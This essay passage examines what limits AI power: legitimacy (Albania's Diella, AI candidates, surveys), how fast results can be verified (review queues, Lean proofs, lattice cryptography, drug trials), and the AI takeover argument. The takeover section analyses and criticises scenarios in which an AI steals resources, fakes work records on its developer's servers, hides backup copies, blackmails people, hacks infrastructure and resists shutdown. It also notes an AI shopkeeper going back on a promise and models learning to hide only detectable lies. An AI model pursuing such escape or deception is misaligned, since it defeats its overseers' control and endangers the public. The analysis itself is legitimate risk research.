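Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that AI already has a fragile kind of legitimacy. People rely on a system's judgement instead of their own when they let it score loans or screen job applicants, because it seems objective and efficient. Its authority comes entirely from the institutions that use it. A government that makes a bad mistake can explain itself, apologise and reform, but people have to do this for an AI system.

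One of their cases is the formula the British government used to assign school-leaving grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the exams. It systematically marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, ministers dropped it within days and used teachers' assessments instead. In another case, a British system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. The government paused parts of it, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that its underlying logic remains in use.

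The difference between the two outcomes suggests that legitimacy depends on who objects. The grades angered hundreds of thousands of families on the same day, while benefit claimants dealt with the fraud system one at a time and had little political influence. These cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often borrowed authority survives. Wimbledon's experience suggests that it can recover if the institution lending it is respected. The club replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. During one match that summer, somebody switched off part of the system by mistake, and it missed several calls. The club apologised, changed the controls and kept the system, and players still accept its calls as final.

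Language models can now explain and apologise fluently, so Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' claim that AI systems have no voice with which to explain themselves is out of date for them. But an apology carries weight when the person making it will behave differently or has something to lose. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper agreed to stop giving discounts but was offering them again within days.

### Authority that nobody can follow

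A system might instead earn authority by governing well. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a superintelligent system with a narrow public mandate, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People could suspend it and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job, but concludes that it would fail several standard requirements for legitimate government.

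The main problem is that people could not follow the AI system's reasons. Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. A decision is opaque if, for example, a company keeps its formula secret, and a court order or better research tools could fix that. A decision is incomprehensible if nobody could follow the reasoning even with full access to it. John Rawls held that political power needs justifications all reasonable citizens could accept. By this standard, an incomprehensible decision fails because citizens cannot assess its justification at all. Requiring the system to reason only in ways people understand would remove much of the advantage it was meant to bring.

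Knowing better than others does not by itself give someone the right to command them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy." A dietitian may know what you should eat but has no right to make you eat it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2016, when it let judges consider scores from a risk-assessment program whose workings were secret, but not treat those scores as decisive in sentencing.

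The best reply, which Rost takes seriously, is that good results may be enough. Few people understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can see whether prices are stable. This also fits Raz's example, in which the hikers need to know only that the guide gets people across. Rost answers that somebody independent must be able to judge the results. Legislators can check inflation, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one, so if one check is weak the others may still work. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, all the checks would weaken together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate it. The system might influence the statistics people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about.

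This argument seems too pessimistic about some results. People can tell whether their tap water is clean or their neighbours are starving without a superintelligence. The argument is more convincing about slow or hidden effects, such as a policy that raises incomes this year and leaves people unable to change course in 20 years. Rost considers only a single system, and acknowledges that several systems with different objectives might check one another.

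More importantly, Rost's argument is about whether people ought to accept such an authority, and they may accept it even if they shouldn't. Most people who comply with a court ruling have never read it. They rely on lawyers who could read it and object. Nobody could check incomprehensible reasoning this way, but people might not notice the lack of a check while things were going well.

### Albania's AI minister

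In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot from the government's online services portal, as the world's first AI minister. He promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". When it appeared on the screens in parliament, it told members, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," DW reported.

The opposition's parliamentary leader called the post unconstitutional, and legal experts told Newsday that Diella's official status might need more work. Opposition members banged on their desks until the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which still passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025). The protest is weak evidence about attitudes to AI, because the main opposition party had also not accepted the election result and might have protested against a human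 minister too.

More than a year later, Diella has a title but no known power to decide anything. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that it was technically still a chatbot and that people might be writing its speeches. The actor who lent it her face and voice is suing the government, saying she agreed only to a portal assistant. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" have a role in tenders. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging tenders, though not the one for Diella. In September 2026, Rama described it to the United Nations as an AI "instrument" for accessible services and accountability (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026), which seems more accurate than "minister".

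Diella's legitimacy would be tested when it rejected a company's bid. The company might accept the decision, appeal to a court, or blame Rama, who is directly responsible for Diella. If it accepted, it would probably be respecting the government's right to award contracts, not the chatbot's. A Facebook user quoted by the Tirana Times predicted that the stealing would continue but Diella would get the blame. The Lowy Institute reports a similar worry in the region that avatars could be used as scapegoats. In that case, politicians would be using an AI as a front, which is the reverse of an AI ruling through a person.

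### Votes, polls and experiments

A few election campaigns have put forward an AI system for office, always with a human as the candidate. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in Tokyo, promising to let AI guide policy, and won about 9% of the vote. In 2024 a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised to let a chatbot make the decisions, won about 3%. AI Steve, the avatar of a businessman standing for the British parliament, won 179 votes, or 0.3%. Unknown independents usually do badly, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-funded AI candidate from a major party would do.

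Opinion polls are larger but mostly measure AI's popularity. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Neither result measures whether people would obey an AI's decision, since someone who wishes AI would slow down may still pay a parking fine issued by a camera and a program.

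In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans and about three-quarters of Chinese respondents favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, while 60% of Americans opposed it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and some respondents may have supported the idea more out of contempt for politicians than confidence in algorithms.

Experiments that vary who makes the decision are more informative. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge different ways of setting the European Union's budget priorities. Participants tended to consider it illegitimate for an algorithm to decide alone. When the algorithm shared the decision with elected politicians, participants rated the process and the result about as highly as those of the existing system, though they still thought the existing system was more democratic.

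In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered a hearing before an AI judge less fair than one before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI heard the parties and gave a decision that was easier to interpret. It also seemed to stem largely from doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough. This suggests that greater capability could bring acceptance, because better systems could remove those doubts. However, the participants judged imaginary cases, and accepting an AI's real ruling, such as one that awards your home to your former spouse, is much harder than calling a procedure fair in a survey.

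Some users care deeply about a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Their devotion resembles what Weber's exceptional leaders inspire, but wanting to keep a companion is different from taking orders from one. An AI might turn such attachment into obedience among a small group, especially given how well models persuade people in experiments, but nobody has shown this at any scale.

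### Credit in mathematics

In mathematics, people accept that AI is capable, but many still refuse to grant it standing. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), twenty-five Fields Medalists acknowledged that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for humans. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, describes it as proposing rules to keep AI from overpowering people in the field. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless lists Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company.

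The disagreement is partly about what mathematics is for. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom argue in *AI and Mathematical Research* (2026) that much of the value of mathematics lies in people understanding and explaining things to one another, and that the field must rethink authorship. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), Kretschmer calls for journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how researchers used AI. Another issue is who answers for mistakes. In 2023, Nature and other journals ruled that a language model cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

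But a proof's validity does not depend on its author's standing. A proof-checking program gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, and other mathematicians can then build on the theorem right away. Refusing Claude credit therefore does little to limit how its proofs can be used. The need for legitimacy limits AI most in decisions such as setting a tax code, where being correct is not enough to make people accept the decision as binding.

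The legitimacy bottleneck is *loosening* for an AI with an operator. People already treat many automated decisions as final, from line calls to loan refusals, because they accept the institution behind them. The bottleneck still binds for making laws, holding office and passing sentence. For an AI acting alone, the bottleneck is *binding*. No sizeable group is known to accept orders from an AI with no person or institution behind it, though an AI that worked through a person willing to act as its front might be hard to detect.

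## The speed of verification

A computer can check the proofs that Claude writes, but few other results are as easy to check. For example, a new alloy may crack after ten years in a power station, and a few hours of testing cannot reveal that.

Verification has two purposes. *Feedback* lets whoever acted learn whether the action worked, as when a cook tastes the soup. *Assurance* gives other people reason to trust a result before they rely on it, as when an inspector visits a kitchen before it opens. One test can serve both purposes. For example, a drug trial shows the company whether its drug works and gives the regulator grounds to approve it.

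Slow feedback limits how fast an AI can learn and how far ahead it can plan. An agent that sees its sales daily can correct its prices 30 times a month, while one that sees them monthly can do so only once. Slow assurance limits an AI's influence, because a correct result changes little until someone checks it. An intruder in a computer network doesn't need assurance, because it acts without permission, but it still needs to know whether its commands worked.

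### When reviewers fall behind

Suppose a team of reviewers can check 25 items a week, such as changes to a program. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review, in weeks, is

average time = 1 ÷ (25 − arrivals per week)

| Arrivals per week | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 weeks (one working day) |
| 24 | 1 week |
| 24.9 | 10 weeks |
| 200 | keeps rising, as the backlog grows by 175 items a week |

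The formula assumes that items arrive at random, that review times vary at random (many short, a few very long), and that the team reviews one item at a time. If items arrived at even intervals and all took equally long to review, no queue would form until arrivals passed 25. Delays build up because items sometimes arrive in bunches, and a team with little slack takes a long time to catch up.

An AI that raises output from 20 items a week to 24 therefore makes the wait five times as long. At 200 items a week, 9,100 are waiting after a year, and the newest will wait seven years. The team could return to a one-day wait by checking only one item in ten, but if 5% of items have a serious fault, about nine faulty ones would go out unchecked every week. A second AI could review the rest, which would help to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses.

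### Proofs

Answers to hard problems can be checked faster in mathematics than in any other field. In Lean, the most widely used proof-checking language, authors write every step of an argument as code, and a small program accepts or rejects it. Before AI could write such code, writing it took years. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. The referees eventually said they were 99% certain of the proof, and Hales's team didn't finish a computer-checked version until 2014.

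On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it within a month. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe the committee's work. They write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. In early November they were still comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones. The formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

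Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language, gives a much smaller example of how such a gap arises, using two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it. A statement that was accidentally too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

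In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. For around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Just reading a formal statement can be a large job. The statement of one famous classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger behind Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

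People also have to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere, and *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version of the Yang–Mills argument is 1,147 pages long. Even so, verification took only a month, which is very fast for a result of this size, and most of that time was spent on the few pages that connect the theorem to the outside world.

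### Encryption

In cryptography, experts can judge a result quickly, but the change that follows can be slow. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main American standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The results included a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their verdict, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out the same day as the results. They found that, against the present standards, the attack needs vastly more computing than older attacks that are already far out of reach. It matters because larger versions of the standards would add less security than experts had believed, and the group expects somebody to improve the attack. Three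 days later NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

These opinions provide limited assurance, because nobody can prove that a better attack does not exist. Cryptographers trust a system mainly because many people have tried to break it and failed. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for new standards, survived about five years of such attempts before two researchers broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core. AI can speed up this verification by supplying more attackers. Anthropic found no better attack on another family of lattice systems and strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favor.

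Replacing encryption takes far longer, usually 10 to 20 years from a new standard to its full use, according to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). Engineers have to revise the rules by which computers connect, then the shared software libraries, the security chips and the systems that issue digital certificates. An application cannot switch until the parts it relies on have switched. Much of this work is buying and installing, but engineers also have to test every new part with everything that connects to it.

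Governments are trying to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) requires American agencies to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and how they sign documents by the end of 2031. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the previous deadline was 2035 and that Google aims for 2029. Yet NIST published the standards in August 2024, so even the new government deadlines allow more than six years from publication. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

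The delay favours attackers, who can use a practical attack the day they find it and can collect encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. The concern also applies to older systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that several AI companies have disclosed separate discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, although American officials see no "immediate and widespread threat".

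### Software

Programmers get feedback in minutes by running tests, which helps explain why AI agents improved so quickly at programming. Making sure that code is good enough to use takes longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' code that had already passed a popular benchmark's tests. In March 2026 it reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human authors, had no chance to respond to comments.

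Reviewers seem to be falling behind, much as the formula predicts. In 2025 the software company Faros AI analysed records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but reviews took 91% longer. Faros sells tools for measuring such teams. The heavy users may also have differed in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

Rework makes the queue worse. If reviewers send back a fraction of the items they see, and each comes back for another look, the number they receive is

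new items ÷ (1 − fraction sent back)

If 20 new items arrive each week and reviewers send back 20% of what they review, they receive 25 items a week, counting resubmissions. That is their whole capacity, so under the earlier assumptions the queue never reaches a stable length. If they send back only 10%, they receive about 22 items a week, and each review takes less than two working days on average. A modest improvement in the quality of the AI's code can therefore make the queue much shorter.

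Better bug reports are worth having, but they can also create more work, because somebody still has to read them and repair the code. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. Fewer than one report in 20 during the previous year had described a real vulnerability, and many were AI-written nonsense. A few months later he said that good reports had mostly replaced the nonsense, and that dealing with them took hours of his day.

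### Medicine

BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, published these averages for drugs in trials between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Main question | Average duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% |

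The stages add up to 10.5 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is among the most advanced drugs with a computational origin. Two American companies, Schrödinger and Nimbus, found it by combining physics simulations with machine learning, so whether AI designed it depends on how broadly one uses the term. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two phase 3 trials and said it would apply for approval. AI played a larger part in rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule, which took about 18 months. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug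 helps patients live longer.

AI might help more by choosing better drugs than by shortening trials. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1 trials, and four of ten in phase 2. If both rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18% of such drugs would reach the market, more than double the usual share. Ten phase 2 results are far too few to rely on, though, and each successful drug would still spend years in trials.

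Some of those years can be avoided. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Governments paid for the stages to overlap, and the virus was spreading so fast that a trial of 30,000 people soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Trials that measure rarer outcomes need more people or more time. If 1% of patients have a stroke each year, a trial needs 20,000 people for one year or 2,000 people for ten to observe 200 strokes. Recruiting more people shortens the wait, but a one-year trial cannot reveal harm that starts in the fifth year.

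Regulators can also allow a treatment to be used while they are still checking it, as Utah does with its acne prescriber. This works best for low-risk treatments, because mistakes could harm the early patients.

### Automated laboratories

Laboratory robots speed up feedback by working all night and running many experiments at once. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst six times as active as the one it started from. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and had cut the cost of production by 40%. The work was done in six rounds because the model needed the results of each round to plan the next.

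The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory shows what can go wrong when a laboratory also automates the checking of its results. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials, all supposedly new, in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The software that identified the products was unreliable, and many were probably known compounds. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly, but the human check of the products took months.

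Using robots to run experiments does not speed up the processes being studied. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, and a study of ageing in mice lasts two years or more. Engineers want steel for hot pipes in power stations to last 100,000 hours, or over 11 years, so they usually test it at higher temperatures for less time and extrapolate.

### Simulations and early signs

The steel test is one of many ways to avoid waiting for an outcome. An experimenter can simulate the outcome on a computer or measure a *surrogate*, which is something that changes sooner and should predict the outcome. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes.

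A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still kill patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with these irregularities were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

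Simulations work best where people have already checked them against reality. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories use simulations and smaller experiments to assess whether the stockpile is still reliable. They can do so partly because they have data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Nobody has comparable data on how a new molecule will affect a human liver over ten years.

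Even a flawed simulation can save a lot of testing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs would be effective, and a simulation passes 90% of these and 5% of the others. It would pass about 59 candidates, nine of them effective. A company would still need real tests to find the nine, but it would test about 59 drugs instead of 1,000.

A more capable AI may make this problem worse, because it searches harder for whatever scores well. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments of 2019, agents learned to push ramps out through the walls of their simulated arena, which would be impossible in the real world. An AI that searched a billion molecules for the best simulated drug could likewise choose one that scored well because of an error in the simulation. Occasional real tests guard against this, and their results can improve the simulation.

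### Whether people will wait

If AI works faster than people can check its output, they may stop checking. A company that waits for reviewers loses customers to one that doesn't, and after a run of good results, review starts to look like a waste of money. On this view, slow verification will not hold AI back for long.

Software provides good evidence for this. In a January 2026 survey by the code-checking company Sonar, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to their project. Sonar benefits from such findings, but people seem more likely to hide careless habits than to invent them.

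Regulators also sometimes accept less evidence. American rules let cancer drugs onto the market on the strength of a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company completes further trials later. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 such approvals that were more than five years old. Of these, 29 had been converted to full approval, but only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. In February 2026, the heads of the Food and Drug Administration announced that one main trial, instead of the traditional two, would normally be enough to approve a new drug.

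Even the Yang–Mills committee came under pressure from mathematicians and physicists, who objected to its withholding OpenAI's material during the review. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still think a short delay is valuable, but decided that the physics community should set the policy. A reader who skips the labels could easily mistake the unassessed material for part of the accepted proof.

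Other cases count against the argument. In 2020 Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine before the large trial began, while American and European regulators waited for trial results even as thousands of people died every day. Cancer regulators postponed the check but didn't abandon it, and ten of the 46 approvals were later withdrawn. People also bring checks back after something breaks. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages, Amazon had told less experienced engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how far AI was to blame.

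People therefore seem most likely to skip a check when mistakes do little harm, or when they surface late and harm someone else. They are more patient when a failure would be visible and someone would be held responsible. Competition could make people less patient, but it has not yet done so in the most dangerous fields.

Skipping assurance also does not make feedback arrive any sooner. A company that releases unreviewed code gains influence sooner, but it learns about the faults from its customers. An AI that treats patients with an untested drug still has to wait to see who recovers, and if it has misjudged the dose, it may repeat the error in its next thousand decisions.

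The verification bottleneck is *loosening* for an AI with an operator. It is largely gone for checking the validity of formal proofs, and it is weakening in software and in laboratory work that robots can run in parallel. It still slows work that depends on long-term effects on people and materials, and any work where AI produces more than reviewers can read. It is also *loosening* for an AI acting alone, but only for work on a computer. Such an AI could run its own code and check its own proofs on any machine it could access, and it would need nobody's approval to act on the results. This rating is an inference from what the same models do for operators, since no known system has tried it alone. For anything physical, the AI would first need a laboratory and would then have to wait for its experiments to finish.

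## Could a far more capable AI get round the bottlenecks?

The ratings so far describe the AI systems of late 2026. A far more capable system might not have to overcome each bottleneck separately. If it got hold of one thing it lacked, such as money, it might exchange that for the others. A well-known argument concludes that such a system could take over the world:

1. A capable enough AI can gain at least one starting resource, such as money, computing or a human helper.
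2. Resources convert into one another. Money buys labour, labour builds and operates machines, and access to accounts yields money.
3. The AI can convert them faster than people notice and respond.
4. Nothing it needs lies beyond conversion.
5. So it can gain decisive power, meaning enough to get its way even if everyone else united against it.

The argument is about what an AI could do if it tried, not whether any would. It applies mainly to an AI acting alone, because an operator who lends an AI resources can usually take them back. But some versions start with an AI that turns its operator's resources against the operator.

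### How the argument developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described six "superpowers", tasks at which an AI might far outdo the rest of civilisation: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. An AI with one superpower could use it to gain others. If it was good only at programming, it might rewrite itself until it could also plan and persuade. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI hides its intentions while it gathers resources, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it.

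Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes, imagines AI systems about as able as remote workers, rather than superhumanly intelligent ones. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. On the estimates Karnofsky uses, the computing that trained one system could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each. They would start on their developer's machines, so they would need servers of their own before turning against the developer. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit people to rent some, or use the developer's servers and fake their work records.

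Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, grants that moving from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial". An AI skilled at hacking still has to beat the defences of its time, and one that wants better weapons may need laboratories and workers. Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He raised this to more than 10% in 2022. He originally gave 40% to the premise closest to the argument above, that some AI systems' pursuit of power would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone.

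Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more confident in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect an AI to pay or blackmail people, hack critical infrastructure, and eventually take control of robots. They admit that nobody can say which moves it would make, but they compare it to Stockfish, a chess engine that beats every human even though nobody can predict its moves.

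The chess comparison works only if the AI starts with enough resources. A version of another engine, Leela, has beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight, so skill can make up for some missing material. But no engine can win with only a king. Much of the dispute over the premises is about whether an AI acting alone would be more like the engine missing a knight or the one with only a king.

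### Gaining a first resource

Current evidence bears more directly on this premise than on any other. For now, honest business looks like a poor way to start, because the agents that tried to sell to strangers lost money. Theft looks more promising, because GPT-6.2 Astra cheaply broke into a simulated company network that nobody was actively defending.

An AI might also receive gifts. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked for money to rent a server. AI Frontiers reports that it accumulated more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations. But its operator, the developer Andy Ayrey, set up the account and controlled the wallet. Much of the sum was the market value of joke coins, whose price would have collapsed if anyone had tried to sell them all.

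An AI also has to keep what it gets. Carlsmith contrasts a system whose laboratory notices it trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down with one that has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers. A far more capable AI could probably get and keep a starting resource, because it could make many attempts and would need only one to succeed. But this alone wouldn't give it much power, since a criminal with $10 million has a starting resource too.

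### Converting one resource into another

Each conversion in the argument already happens. Andon Market's AI manager turned money into labour by hiring staff, and the thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank turned access into money. But the argument works only if each round leaves the AI with more than it spent. When agents spent $1,000 on advertising to make money, they earned back less than that.

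*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses an economic model to show when such a process would make an AI more powerful than everyone else. In this model, anyone can seize everything that belongs to weaker people. The AI starts with nothing and spends part of what it seizes on becoming stronger. It continues as long as the next increase in strength brings in more than it costs.

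Suppose people own 100 units of resources in total, spread evenly from the weakest person (strength 0) to the strongest (strength 1). If an AI must spend 40s² units to reach strength s, each increase in strength brings in more than it uses, even at the top. The AI takes all 100 units and has 60 left after spending 40. If it must spend 100s² units, further increases use more than they bring in once it is halfway up, so it stops after seizing 50 units and spending 25. A takeover therefore depends on how fast the resources needed to gain strength rise, as well as on how able the AI is. An AI that starts with nothing must also be able to take the first step without spending any resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI would start by persuading people or trading services with them.

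The model rules out alliances, which favours the AI. Even in the case where the AI ends up with everything, it has only 40 units left after taking on the weaker half of humanity, while the stronger half still holds 50. In reality, those people could unite against it.

Turning capability into power also depends on people and institutions that can refuse to cooperate. A government can freeze a bank account, and a person holding money for an AI can keep it. Critics of takeover stories add that leaders such as Napoleon won followers partly through their physical presence and record of victories, which an AI on a screen would lack. Defenders reply that many people have ruled through someone else, and that AI systems get practice from millions of conversations. The persuasion experiments support the defenders when the request is small, such as signing a petition. Nobody has tested whether an AI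 could hold together a large organisation that was breaking the law.

With current evidence, we can test the conversions one at a time, and some of them work, but there is no example of an AI completing the whole loop alone and ending with more than it started with.

### Whether people would respond in time

A popular reply to the takeover argument is that people would have many chances to stop such an AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as an argument from checkpoints. People decide whether to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, or give an AI access to weapons of mass destruction, and they can also switch it off. On this argument, people can prevent a catastrophe because they could intervene at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's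 advice on a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly through misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists more promising than the later ones, but they doubt even the earlier ones. Developers might not recognise a dangerous system, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. They might also fail to agree to stop. None of the leading companies joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Once a superintelligence existed, it could make money on financial markets, exploit software flaws that nobody else knew about, and hide backup copies. It might become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do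 great damage.

The reply about the later checkpoints relies heavily on Swoboda and colleagues' definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. Such an AI would presumably plan better than its opponents, but it might not already have backups in the right places when they noticed it. The checkpoints argument has a gap too, because people who could intervene may choose not to.

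Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first and get caught, which would give people a warning. He doubts this would be enough. Training a system not to lie may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems would make fewer attempts that were bound to fail, so the problem might seem to go away just as it got worse. Some developers might carry on despite the warnings, much as emissions are still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. But accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to build far fewer of them, and Carlsmith thinks a frightening AI failure could bring a similarly strong reaction.

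RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computers. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so widely. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

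The exercise is useful evidence about how unprepared officials might be, but weak evidence about whether an AI could get that far, because the scenario assumed the spread.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes a similar criticism of a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Its developer does no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects an AI even though the plague lasts for years. Kraus points out that people could make Sable's task harder at each obstacle it gets past. For example, developers could guard their models better, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes.

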